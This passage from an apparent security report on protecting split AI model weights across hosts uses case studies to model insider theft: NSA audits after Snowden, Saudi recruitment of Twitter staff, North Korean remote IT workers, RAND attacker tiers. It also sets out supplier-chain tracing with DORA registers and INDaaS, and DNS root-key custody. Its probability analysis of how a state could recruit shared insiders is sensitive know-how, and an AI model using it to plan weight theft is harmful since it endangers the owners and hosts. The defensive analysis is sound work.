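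Congress also ordered an audit, which the Department of Defense Inspector General reported in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report was secret until June 2017, when the department released a redacted version in response to a public-records request (Government Executive, 2017).

The NSA had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 measures were complete. Auditors from the Department of Defense Inspector General chose seven they considered especially important and visited four sites. They found only two of the seven were fully effective.

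| Measure | Finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different levels of access | Effective |
| Count administrators and remove access they don't need | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly effective |
| Require a second form of authentication from administrators | Partly effective |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effective |
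| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable drives | Not effective |

Unlocked server racks weakened the two-person rule for machine rooms. The auditors saw them at three of the four sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. Someone who got into one of those rooms could have reached the equipment in the unlocked racks.

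The NSA's attempt to cut the number of privileged users went wrong at the start because the agency didn't know how many it had. Officials said they had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet they no longer had. In the summer of 2013, the NSA revoked some users' privileges and made them reapply with a reason. This gave it a better count, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the NSA had culled its systems administrators. Both findings can be true, since an agency can remove unnecessary access one year and approve more access the next.

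The NSA's count of people authorized to move data on removable drives was also unreliable. The list of those people had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures. In early 2014 the NSA asked everyone who wanted this authority to apply for it. It received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the earlier total and recorded the difference as a reduction. Approvals then increased for the next 12 months.

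In its reply, the NSA called its progress "a good news story" and said it had to balance security against intelligence work that changed daily. Its technology director asked the auditors to describe the agency's approach as tactical and urgent. The auditors agreed that no agency can eliminate insider risk but kept their finding that the NSA had acted without a strategy or a way to measure results.

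Martin was taking documents home during this period. The newest document he took came from Cyber Command and is dated August 17, 2016, more than three years into the program. The court papers don't identify the system it came from, so it doesn't prove that any particular measure failed. His last job ended on August 29, the date on the auditors' report.

The audit suggests that a host might not know how many people can reach its share, so a model owner should not fill in the table of reach just by asking each host for that number. The owner should ask for the list of accounts, compare it with a new list every few months, and check any statement by a host that it has "completed" a reduction.

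### How far the comparison holds for hosts

The cases are fairly good evidence that people in support roles can access data across divisions that restrict everyone else. The NSA separated analysts by need to know, but gave an administrator access to many analysts' files. The agencies that used Opexus were separate organizations, but their data was all on Opexus's servers. A model owner who looks only at the hosts' organization charts would miss the same kind of overlap.

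But Snowden's case is weaker evidence about separate companies. He worked inside one agency's systems and on a network that other agencies had deliberately joined. Three independent hosts would each have their own network and identity system, the software that controls which accounts exist and what they can open. An administrator with Snowden's powers at host A could copy A's share, search every drive at A and use colleagues' logins, but would still have nothing from B or C. Snowden's case is closely comparable only if something connects the hosts' systems, such as a contractor's remote-support account or an owner's tool for deploying code to all of them.

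A thief also gains much less from each division crossed when the data is split into shares. Every document that Snowden or Martin took was readable by itself, so access to even one compartment was useful, whereas a single share is useless alone. A share from before the last refresh also can't be combined with newer ones, while prosecutors could still charge Martin over a 20-year-old document because it was still classified.

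The comparison with government may make hosts look safer than they are, because competing hosts have no common database for checking each other's clearances. If host A turned away a contractor's technician, host B would probably never hear of it. US agencies do have such a database, and it still failed in Snowden's case. The NSA checked his record in March 2009 and found nothing wrong. An entry appeared soon afterward, but the NSA didn't learn of it because the database's alert didn't work. The following year the CIA refused to give him access because of that entry, yet he was back in an NSA post by 2012.

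Opexus is the closest match because its employees could reach data from several customers that were separate organizations. The case resembles hosts that share an operator or an administrative contractor, so it provides little evidence about hosts with fully separate staff.

As with the studies of contractors' thefts, we can't calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many people had similar access, and the published audit blacks out the NSA's figures. To use invented numbers, one thief among 1,000 administrators over ten years would mean a yearly chance of one in 10,000 per person, and one among 10,000 would mean one in 100,000. For the 40 people in the earlier example who could each reach every share, the yearly risk of a theft would then be about 0.4% or 0.04%. Even with a correct headcount, the rate could be too low because it would leave out undiscovered thieves, as a count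 made in 2015 would have left out Martin.

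## How a state could use one insider to obtain several shares

A state that wants a divided secret can recruit someone who already works at a host or send someone to apply for a job there, rather than wait for an administrator like Snowden to act on his own. If the state needs all three shares and nobody works for more than one host, it needs at least three insiders. It needs only one if a single contractor's technician can reach all three shares.

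### One approach or three

Let r be the probability that an employee reports an approach by a state's recruiter. Suppose for simplicity that every employee who doesn't report the approach agrees to help, and that a single report ends the operation. The state then recruits one insider with probability 1 − r. If employees decide independently, it recruits three with probability (1 − r)³.

With r = 0.3, the state has a 70% chance of obtaining all three shares through one shared technician and a 34.3% chance through three separate employees. The values of r here are invented.

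| Chance that an employee reports | One shared insider | Three separate insiders | Advantage of the shared insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 2 times |
| 70% | 30% | 2.7% | 11 times |

Separate staff are worth little at hosts where hardly anyone reports an approach, and a great deal where most people do.

Many people would refuse and say nothing. Suppose 20% agree, 30% report the approach and 50% refuse quietly, and that the recruiter tries someone else after each quiet refusal. The recruiter then has a 40% chance of finding a willing person before anyone reports. The chance of doing this at three hosts is only 6.4%, so recruiting one technician shared by all three makes the state more than six times as likely to succeed.

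The assumption that one report ends the operation is more doubtful. An employee of host A may report an approach to A's security staff, who tell nobody else. The state could then start again with different people. At 34.3% per attempt, it would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, slightly better than its chance with a single approach to a shared technician. The owner should therefore require hosts to pass on such reports quickly, so that it can warn the other hosts and refresh the shares.

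The employees' decisions whether to report may not be independent either. If the same recruiter uses the same cover story at every host, how convincing it is will affect all three decisions. Suppose 10% of employees report a convincing story and 50% report a poor one, and the recruiter's story is equally likely to be either. The average reporting rate is still 30%, but the chance that all three recruitments go unreported rises from 34% to 43%.

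Sella Nevo led the work on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). In an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo doubted that the head of an AI company could name 50 employees who were each 98% certain not to steal the weights. According to the interview, even with 50 such employees, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is only a little over a third.

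With the same numbers, separate staff make it much less likely that all three shares could be leaked. If 50 people could each reach all three shares, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was willing to leak them. With a different 50 at each host, the chance of finding a willing person at every host would be about 26%. Cutting each group to ten lowers the chance to 18% with shared staff and 0.6% with separate staff. Keeping the groups small therefore reduces the risk by a much larger factor when they are also separate.

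### Four ways to get an insider

The most familiar way is to recruit someone already in the job by offering money or appealing to a belief or grievance. RAND points out that recruiters can hide whom they work for, which makes them more persuasive and reduces the risk to the state if the employee reports them. Splitting the weights may help the recruiter, who could truthfully say that one share reveals nothing.

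A state can also place an agent at a host by having them apply for a job. The state approaches nobody who already works there, so r no longer matters, and the main obstacle is the hiring process. RAND considers placement more costly than opportunistic recruitment, but says it can provide more reliable access. It also says many organizations select candidates on similar criteria, so a state needs to adjust an agent's preparation only slightly for each one. An applicant prepared for host A could probably apply to B and C too, or to a contractor that serves all three.

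States have reportedly put great effort into placing one maintenance worker. According to a Yahoo News report cited by RAND, the operation behind Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear program, set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the Natanz nuclear site.

A state can also coerce an insider who doesn't want to help. RAND notes that a state can threaten a target's relatives, and cites an accusation that Russia threatened to kill Ukrainian intelligence officers' families unless the officers spied for it. A state might also put a citizen's immigration status abroad at risk by refusing to renew their passport, though this isn't one of RAND's examples. A host can't remove this leverage, but it can make reporting a threat safer by promising that employees who do so won't lose their jobs.

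Finally, a state can buy access through an intermediary, such as a consultant or a business contact, so the employee may never deal with an official. The bribed support agents in the Coinbase case might not have been able to tell whether a criminal or a government was paying them.

### Saudi Arabia's contacts inside Twitter

The best-documented case of a state using employees of an American technology company involves two people at Twitter. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Abouammo* (2024) describes how it began.

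Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, in 2013 to work with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. In June 2014 he arranged a tour of its San Francisco offices for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. That December, in London, Binasaker gave him a watch that Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They discussed an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption.

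Soon afterward, Abouammo began using an internal tool to look up the account's email address and phone number. In February 2015, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. He sent the same amount twice more after Abouammo left Twitter that May.

A second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, met Binasaker in May 2015 and then repeatedly accessed the same account. Abouammo later told FBI agents that he felt bad about having introduced Alzabarah to Saudi officials. The two approaches weren't independent, because the first contact led to the second. A state could use an insider at host A who knows people at B and C in the same way.

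Prosecutors also alleged that an intermediary, Ahmed Almutairi, arranged meetings and passed messages between the employees and the Saudi government, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. The complaint alleged that someone accessed data from more than 6,000 accounts, as Court TV's *Former Twitter worker convicted of spying for Saudi Arabia* reported.

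When Twitter confronted Alzabarah, he left the United States the next day and resigned by email on the way. In 2019 the authorities believed that he and Almutairi were in Saudi Arabia. A host that suspects an employee of copying a share should tell the owner and give the hosts time to refresh the shares before it confronts the employee.

In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of six charges, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him of five others. The Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison* announced his sentence that December. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentencing. In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one conviction, for falsifying a document, because prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong state. The ruling did not affect his other convictions, according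 to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

The trial judge found only circumstantial evidence that Abouammo passed on what he looked up, since investigators never recovered his encrypted messages to Binasaker. The payments, $300,000 plus the watch, are better documented. An insider would probably want much more for a share of a frontier model, but even ten times as much would be a small expense for a state.

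The case is weaker evidence about separate hosts because both men worked for one company and could read the data as soon as they opened it.

### North Korean workers on many payrolls

One North Korean scheme obtained remote IT jobs at more than 100 American companies. From about 2021 to October 2024, Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and others helped North Korean workers pose as US residents, using the identities of more than 80 real people. The scheme earned over $5 million for the North Korean government. In April 2026 the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* announced prison terms of 108 months for Kejia Wang and 92 months for Zhenxing Wang.

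Helpers in the United States received and kept the laptops that employers sent to their new employees, and let the workers use them from abroad. The employers thought they were sending the laptops to the workers' homes. Kejia Wang supervised at least five helpers, who together hosted hundreds of computers. SecurityWeek reported that US authorities raided 29 such "laptop farms" in 16 states in June 2025.

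Someone who works at hosts A, B and C at the same time can copy all three shares before the next refresh. The table of reach would list this person under three names, each with one mark, so the owner would count three people instead of one. The same problem arises if three workers answer to one manager, because each host would see an ordinary remote employee with access to a single share. The smallest risk group would have three members, but the state wouldn't need to persuade each of them separately.

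It is unclear whether any one worker in the Wangs' scheme held two jobs at the same time. The scheme involved more companies than stolen identities, which suggests that some identities were used for more than one job, though perhaps not at once. But one organization did have people inside many companies over the same period.

The main purpose seems to have been to earn wages, but some workers also reached sensitive files. Between January 19 and April 2, 2024, one person overseas accessed the laptop and files of a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen data included export-controlled technical information. The Justice Department doesn't say how much the thief took. At one megabyte per second, someone could copy a 560-gigabyte share 11 times in those 74 days.

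This method wouldn't work for a job replacing drives, because the technician has to turn up in person. It is more of a threat when hosts hire remote administrators or engineers who deploy code. Hosts could make it harder by meeting new administrators in person and checking whether laptops for supposedly unrelated employees are going to the same address. But one helper might keep a laptop from each of three hosts in the same house, and no host would notice this from its own records.

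The clearest evidence of how states use insiders comes from companies that were protecting something other than model weights, because neither the OpenAI recorder case nor Linwei Ding's theft from Google is a proven case of state recruitment.

### RAND's five categories of attacker

RAND sorts attacks on AI companies into five categories by the resources behind them. Its July 2026 report on research secrets reprints the definitions unchanged.

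| Category | People involved | Time | Budget, up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
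| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with state support | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND doesn't discuss split weights, but its categories help show how a shared technician changes the threat. A technician who can reach every share and steals them alone is an OC3 threat. Recruiting and coordinating three people at separate companies looks more like an OC4 operation. Separate staff might therefore protect the weights from most criminals and lone employees, but one shared contractor could remove that protection. Separate staff are less of an obstacle to a leading state, because RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

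The experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed about how feasible many forms of human intelligence operations were, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. RAND's second security level is not meant to stop insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A host's claim to meet this level therefore gives the owner little assurance about the host's staff.

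In the 2026 report, RAND added risks from former employees and from people who draw out secrets in apparently innocent conversation. The experts at its workshop consistently rated human intelligence the most important kind of threat. That ranking applies to research secrets, which an employee can reveal in conversation, and RAND didn't revise its judgment about weights. But conversation could still help a state that wanted shares, because a host's employee might mention which firm repairs the servers.

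### What still makes the theft difficult

A state with a willing insider still has to get the shares out. RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. This should be true of a share too, especially if someone copies it over a network that doesn't normally carry so much data. Size helps less when hosts constantly exchange data to run the model, or when a technician can leave with an unencrypted drive. An insider can also draw suspicion without moving much data, as Alzabarah did when Twitter questioned him about lookups that involved very little.

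The state also gains nothing until it has enough shares. If it needs three and recruits insiders at only two hosts, it has spent money and risked exposure for two sets of random-looking numbers. This deters a criminal who wants a quick sale. A state can store two shares and wait for the third, so deterring it depends on the hosts refreshing the shares in the meantime.

Separate insiders must also have access during the same period. Suppose the state has a usable insider at each of three hosts half the time, independently of the others. All three would be in place only an eighth of the time, whereas a shared technician could reach all three hosts half the time. But a patient state doesn't need the three insiders to overlap for long.

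Refreshing works much better against thieves who act independently. If three unconnected employees each copied a share in a randomly chosen month of the same year, and the hosts refreshed monthly, the three shares would have only a 1 in 144 chance of matching. A buyer who collected shares from such thieves would almost always end up with a useless set. A state that directs all three employees can tell them to act in the same month, and a state that controls a technician shared by the hosts doesn't have to coordinate anyone.

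## How to trace subcontractor and staffing chains

To find a shared technician before a recruiter does, a model owner has to trace each host's suppliers down to the firm that pays the technician. The owner has no contract with these suppliers, known as fourth parties, so it has to identify them from published lists, audit reports and its own contracts with the hosts.

### What a customer can see

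The contract is the best place to start, because the owner can ask for almost anything before signing it. The clause requiring each host to name its server operators could also cover every other firm whose staff can reach the share. It should bind the host's suppliers too. Otherwise, a host could truthfully name its maintenance company without learning that the company gets its technicians from a staffing agency.

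An owner who lacks the bargaining power to get such a clause can still read the host's public list of subprocessors, the outside firms that may handle customers' data. These lists exist mainly to protect personal data. However, Microsoft (2025) defines customer data as everything a customer provides through its online services, including files and software, so its list should cover firms that handle a share of the weights.

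Microsoft also tells customers before it adds a subprocessor. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days*, customers used to get at least six months' notice of most new subprocessors, and terms published in May 2026 added a 30-day notice period for AI subprocessors. Thirty days is long enough to refresh the shares, but probably too short to find another host and move a share there.

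### Firms that work for both Google and Microsoft

Google's current list for its cloud and the list that Microsoft issued in February 2025 have at least seven firms in common.

| Firm | Work for Google's cloud | Work for Microsoft's online services |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Technical support for all services | Contract staff; installs and operates equipment for one database service |
| Infosys | Technical support for all services | Contract staff |
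| Tata Consultancy Services | Technical support for all services | Contract staff |
| HCL America | Technical support for a data-transfer device | Contract staff |
| Eviden USA (formerly Atos IT Solutions and Services) | Manages the hosting environment for rented servers | Contract staff |
| TELUS International AI | Transcribes voice recordings | Contract staff |
| NetApp | Technical support for its storage service | Deploys and operates its storage service |

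If two clouds use the same firm, that doesn't prove that the same people work for both. The largest of these firms employ hundreds of thousands of people and may keep their clients' teams apart. Suppose a firm has 1,000 support engineers and picks 20 at random for each cloud. The chance that at least one engineer works for both is about one in three.

Much of this work would not expose a share either. Google's outside technical support firms get involved when a customer asks for help, so they may never gain access through an owner who never opens a support case. Eviden deserves a closer look because it monitors and manages the environment around customers' servers. Google says Eviden's staff don't need access to customers' data for this, but the owner would want to know whether they could get it.

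Microsoft's list is less specific. It names 34 organizations whose contract staff help operate and maintain its online services, but doesn't identify the service for most of them. An Infosys engineer, for example, might work on Azure's servers or on email. Insight Global, which supplied some of the digital escorts, is among the 34.

An owner may be able to avoid a shared support firm. Microsoft lets customers ask who is working on a support case and request a different supplier. Google lets customers restrict support to certain countries, but this wouldn't keep its suppliers separate from Microsoft's, since Accenture, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services all offer Google's US-only support.

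Comparing names alone can miss shared firms. Microsoft's list has Atos IT Solutions and Services where Google's has Eviden USA, but an earlier version of Google's list gives both names for the same company. Both clouds also list it at the same street address in Irving, Texas. Its owner has changed from Atos to a holding company that belongs to the French state. The parent-company column in Microsoft's list gives Tech Mahindra for both Allyis and Zen3, a connection their names don't show.

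More seriously, the lists omit some firms with hands-on access. Google's list names only its own subsidiaries for data-center operations. It omits Global Switch, Google's reported landlord in Paris, and Akkodis, which employed technicians at Google's South Carolina site under its old name, Modis. Google may no longer use Akkodis, or it may not count replacing parts as handling customers' data. Microsoft's list omits CoreWeave, perhaps because Microsoft used CoreWeave's capacity only for its own teams, but a customer can't tell from the list whether that's the reason.

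### What an audit report leaves out

Many hosts offer customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the host's security controls, such as how it decides who can enter a server room. If a supplier is responsible for some of those controls, the host can choose the inclusive method, in which the auditor also examines the supplier's controls, or the carve-out method, in which the host describes what it expects of the supplier and the auditor doesn't examine the supplier's controls. Carve-outs are probably more attractive to hosts because the inclusive method needs the supplier's cooperation.

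Equinix's *SOC 2 Report for Global Data Center Housing Services*, which covers the year to October 2022, has a small carve-out. The auditor didn't examine the outside firms that handled environmental protection (against hazards such as fire and flooding) at one data center in Chicago and one in Seoul. The auditor's favorable opinion of Equinix holds only if those firms did their part.

Providing environmental protection doesn't give anyone a share of the weights. But a host could carve its landlord out of its audit in the same way, and the landlord could carve out the company that supplies its guards. The owner of the weights might then collect favorable reports on the host and the landlord without any auditor having checked the guards.

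Some suppliers may not appear in the report even as a carve-out. If a staffing agency's technicians work under the host's rules and supervision, the auditor may treat them much like employees and have no reason to mention the agency. The owner should ask each host for the names of its carved-out suppliers and, separately, its staffing agencies.

### The EU's register of suppliers

European banks have to do much of this mapping by law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. AI developers could copy the register's format, though DORA wasn't written for them.

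*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) lays out the register as a set of linked tables. The financial firm ranks each supplier by its place in the chain. A company the firm has a contract with is rank 1, that company's subcontractor is rank 2, and so on. One table, template B_05.02, has a row for each supplier, with the contract number, the type of service, the supplier's identification code and rank, and the code of the company it supplies.

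A model owner could keep a simplified version. In this invented example, host A rents space from Larch, which uses Birch for repairs, while host B hires Birch directly.

| Contract | Supplier | Rank | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Host A | 1 | Model owner |
| A | Larch Data Centers | 2 | Host A |
| A | Birch Repairs | 3 | Larch Data Centers |
| B | Host B | 1 | Model owner |
| B | Birch Repairs | 2 | Host B |

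Sorting the rows by supplier shows that Birch works under both contracts. Host A might never have heard of Birch.

Companies in the register need a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that stays the same when a company changes its name, or an EU equivalent. With such codes, Atos IT Solutions and Eviden USA would have matched automatically. Another table records each supplier's ultimate parent.

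The register also has a column for the date of the last audit of certain suppliers. A supplier's own certificates don't count as audits, so a bank that had only read a SOC 2 report would presumably have to enter December 31, 9999, the code for "no audit."

Banks only have to list subcontractors that "effectively underpin" a service supporting a critical or important function, which means that disrupting their work would impair the service's security or continuity. In *ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, Huertas and Schmidt advise banks to get timely notice of important changes in subcontracting and to keep the right to refuse them or end the contract if the risk increases.

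Asking what would happen if a supplier stopped work is a better test for outages than for theft. If the firm that collects a host's old drives stopped coming for a week, the service would run as usual, so a bank using this test might leave the firm out. But the firm would still have the drives it had already collected. A model owner should instead ask what each supplier could copy.

DORA's register also covers only technology services. In September 2026 the European Banking Authority published separate guidelines on suppliers of other services, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026). Security guards would presumably fall under those guidelines, so an owner who copied only the DORA tables would leave guards out.

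### The 19 critical providers

European regulators can combine the registers to see which suppliers many firms share. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the EU's three financial supervisors did this. They collected the registers, assessed how much the financial system depended on each supplier and how easily firms could replace it, then let the suppliers respond.

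On November 18, 2025, the supervisors named 19 critical providers. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the following groups:

- Cloud companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.
- IT service firms: Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services.
- Colocation operators: Equinix and InterXion.
- Telecom companies: Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange.
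- Software and financial-data companies: Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG and SAP.

Accenture and Tata Consultancy Services are also among the firms that Google and Microsoft share. Huertas and Schmidt note that several of the 19 depend on others in the list for services such as colocation. A bank that spreads its work across several clouds may therefore be less diversified than it thinks, and the same could be true of a model owner with several hosts.

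No neocloud is on the list, and neither is Anthropic or OpenAI. The supervisors are supposed to update it every year, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), but Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), published on December 3, still refers to the 19 named in 2025. Officials indicated the day before that AI developers would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable.

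No regulator collects supplier maps from the hosts of a split model, so the model's owner would have to combine them. The owner would also have much less power than financial supervisors, who can inspect a critical provider and publicize its failure to follow their recommendations. Morgan Lewis notes that, as a last resort, financial firms may have to stop using the provider.

An owner that sells to European banks may have a little more leverage with its hosts. If a bank used the model for an important function, the owner would be rank 1 in the bank's register, the hosts rank 2, and the hosts' important technology subcontractors rank 3. The owner could tell the hosts that it needs their suppliers' names for its customers as well as for its own security.

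### How INDaaS finds hidden links

Filling in a register by hand is slow and error-prone. INDaaS (Independence-as-a-Service) is a research system that collects much of its information automatically. Zhai and three colleagues published it in 2014 to help cloud companies and their customers find hidden links that could cause outages.

Such links can exist between competitors. Zhai describes a storm in Dublin that disabled a local power source and its backup generator, taking down both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the region for many hours. A customer using each cloud as a backup for the other would have lost both.

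An INDaaS customer first specifies which systems to compare and how much redundancy they should have. Programs at each provider then record network routes, hardware parts and software packages in a common format. One record might show that a server reaches the internet through a particular switch, and another that a database uses a particular code library. Zhai also considered power supplies but found no systematic way to collect that information with widely available tools.

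The next step is to build a fault graph, a diagram of how small failures combine into a large one. Suppose a service keeps copies of its data on three servers that all connect through one switch. The service fails only if all three servers are unavailable, but a server is unavailable if either it or the switch breaks. The designer expected that three components would have to break, but the switch alone is enough. Zhai calls the switch an unexpected risk group because fewer components have to fail than the designer intended.

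For large systems, INDaaS can look for risk groups by repeatedly making random components fail and checking whether the service survives. This is faster than an exact search but can miss some groups. On a cloud structure with 27,648 servers and 2,880 switches and routers, the prototype found about 90% of the relevant dependencies within three hours.

That would be a good result for preventing outages, because accidents aren't aimed at the remaining 10%. A thief might target that 10%, but with only three hosts the owner can run an exact search.

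### Comparing lists without revealing them

Cloud companies rarely want to show competitors their suppliers. INDaaS has a private mode for this, which uses private set intersection cardinality to count the items two lists share without revealing what they are.

One way for two hosts to find shared suppliers is for each to scramble both supplier lists with its own secret key. The method must give the same result whichever host scrambles first. Suppose hosts A and B turn each supplier's identification code into a number, so that A's suppliers become 2 and 5, and B's become 2 and 7. To scramble a number, A raises it to the power 3, B raises it to the power 5, and both keep only the remainder after division by 23.

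| | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2, 5 | 2, 7 |
| After the host scrambles its own list | 8, 10 | 9, 17 |
| After the other host scrambles it again | 16, 19 | 16, 14 |

The number 16 appears in both final lists, so the hosts have one supplier in common. If each host also shuffles the other's list before returning it, neither can tell which supplier matched. A real system would use far larger numbers, because this example has so few possible keys that anyone could try them all.

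INDaaS uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two lists have in common divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. This could mislead a model owner. If host A has 40 suppliers, host B has 50, and they have one in common, their similarity is only about 1%, but that one supplier might be able to reach both shares of the weights.

### Applying the method to staff and suppliers

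Zhai built INDaaS to find machines and software that could fail together. The owner could extend it to staff and suppliers to find which firms or people could together leak enough shares to reconstruct the weights.

Suppose each host lists the firms that could obtain its share:

| Host | Firms |
|---|---|
| A | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| B | Birch, Dogwood, Elm |
| C | Cedar, Elm, Fir |

The owner would learn from a private comparison that each pair of hosts has one firm in common and that no firm serves all three. The owner could then conclude, without knowing the firms' names, that three different firms can each reach two hosts.

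If any two shares are enough to recover the weights, Birch, Cedar and Elm are each a risk group of one. If all three shares are needed, no firm can act alone, but any two of these firms can reach every host. In either case, replacing Birch at host A wouldn't change the size of the smallest risk group. The owner would have to remove all three overlaps to increase it.

The hosts should run a second comparison on individuals, because two hosts can share a worker without sharing a firm. A technician might work for Alder at host A and for Fir at host C, which the comparison of firms would not show. The lists should include anyone who has left since the last refresh.

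A fault graph can represent a two-person rule. If an engineer needs an approver to deploy code, the graph shows a leak only when both take part. INDaaS's private mode can't include this detail, so it would count the engineer as able to act alone, and the hosts would look less safe than they are. Zhai found that secure multi-party computation could compare more detailed information but was practical only for small datasets, though lists of a few hundred staff might be small enough.

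A dishonest host could hide a shared supplier by leaving it off its list. It could also spy on a competitor by adding a supplier such as Insight Global to its list and checking whether the count rose by one. The owner could have an auditor check each list against the host's invoices and door records before the comparison, and could limit how often the hosts repeat it.

### Gaps in the records

Registers and subprocessor lists generally name firms, not people. The owner can use them to find an agency that serves two hosts, but not to tell whether it sends the same technician to both. The owner needs the hosts' records of badges, logins and repair visits to check that.

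Long chains are also hard to follow because every supplier has to disclose the next one. If each supplier does so 80% of the time, the owner has about a 51% chance of getting the three disclosures needed to find a firm at rank 4. If the same firm is at rank 4 under both A and B, the owner sees the overlap only if both chains are complete, which happens about 26% of the time.

The host usually decides which suppliers are important enough to mention, and may judge this by cost or by the effect on its service. A small company that sends one technician twice a year would rank low by either measure. To avoid relying on the host's judgment, the owner can ask for a list of every firm whose staff received a badge or an account during the year, however small its contract.

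The records also go out of date. Microsoft published versions of its separate list of support suppliers dated March 12 and April 15 (Microsoft, 2026). An owner who checked it once a year could miss several changes. If two hosts updated their registers every January, a contractor that worked for both from February to October might never appear in either. The owner should have the lists compared again whenever a host gives notice of a new firm, before that firm starts work.

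Adding individuals would fill some of these gaps but create privacy problems. To recognize the same person at two hosts, the owner needs something more distinctive than a name. DORA's register already allows passport or national identity numbers for self-employed suppliers. Extending this to thousands of technicians would mean collecting sensitive data about people, most of whom have no access to a share, and privacy law might not allow it. Passport numbers also change, and the owner would still count a worker with three stolen identities as three people.

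A list of everyone who can reach several shares would also be very useful to a state looking for someone to recruit, so the owner should avoid keeping one. Instead, each host could keep its own staff records, compare scrambled identity numbers with the other hosts, and reveal a name to the owner only when there is a match. The owner could delete the name once that person had lost access to all but one host and the hosts had refreshed the shares.

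## Separate custodians and multi-party key ceremonies

Once an owner knows which people its hosts share, it needs rules to keep custody of the shares separate. Three such rules are easy to confuse. Two-person control requires two authorized people to be present for one act, such as opening a server. Split knowledge means that no one person holds the whole secret. Disjoint custody means that nobody has access to two shares, so a technician who can reach host A's share can't also reach host B's.

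Suppose host A encrypts its drives and splits the drive key into two halves. Two contract technicians, Ruiz and Chen, hold one half each, and both must be present whenever anyone opens a server. A therefore has two-person control and split knowledge, and an auditor who visited A would find nothing wrong. But the contractor also sends Ruiz and Chen to host B, where they hold both halves of B's drive key. If any two shares are enough to recover the weights, Ruiz and Chen can steal them together. If B had to use two other people, the theft would require four people.

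The gap between separate and shared custodians widens with more hosts. If a thief needs all three shares and each host requires two people, the smallest risk group has six members when each host has its own custodians, but only two when the same pair serves all three hosts.

### The internet's root key

The best-documented system of separate custodians protects the root key of the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.com into network addresses. Computers use digital signatures to check that nobody altered the directory's answers in transit, and those signatures all trace back to this key, called the key signing key (KSK). PTI, an affiliate of the internet-names nonprofit ICANN, holds the key under the rules in its *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025).

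PTI usually uses the KSK only four times a year. Another company, Verisign, signs the root zone (the directory's top level) with its own keys, and PTI uses the KSK to sign those keys. Each signing covers three months. IANA's public calendar, *Root KSK Ceremonies*, lists four ceremonies for 2026, the last on November 12.

Unlike split model weights, the root zone key signing key (KSK) is stored as complete copies in hardware security modules (HSMs), which are tamper-resistant devices that sign with a key without revealing it. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) divides the ability to switch on an HSM among several people, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets the number of people for each role. *Root KSK Management in 2020*, by PTI's president, Davies (2020), places the HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

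| Role | Task | Needed to sign | May serve both sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Runs the event; holds a key that fits every deposit box | 1 | Yes |
| Internal witness | Confirms that each step follows procedure | 2 | Yes |
| Safe controller 1 | Knows the combination of the safe with the HSMs | 1 | No |
| Safe controller 2 | Knows the combination of the safe with the credentials | 1 | No |
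| Crypto officer | Holds the second key to one deposit box | 3 of 7 | No |
| System administrator | Fixes equipment | 1 | Yes |
| Recovery key share holder | Keeps one of seven shares of a backup key | None | Yes |

The administrator and a witness enter the safe room together. At least two authorized people must stay there while anyone is inside, which the door rule that Equinix offers tenants does not require. The two safe controllers open their safes. Three crypto officers each unlock a deposit box with their own key and the administrator's, and take out a sealed bag containing a credential. They each insert their credential into the HSM and enter a PIN.

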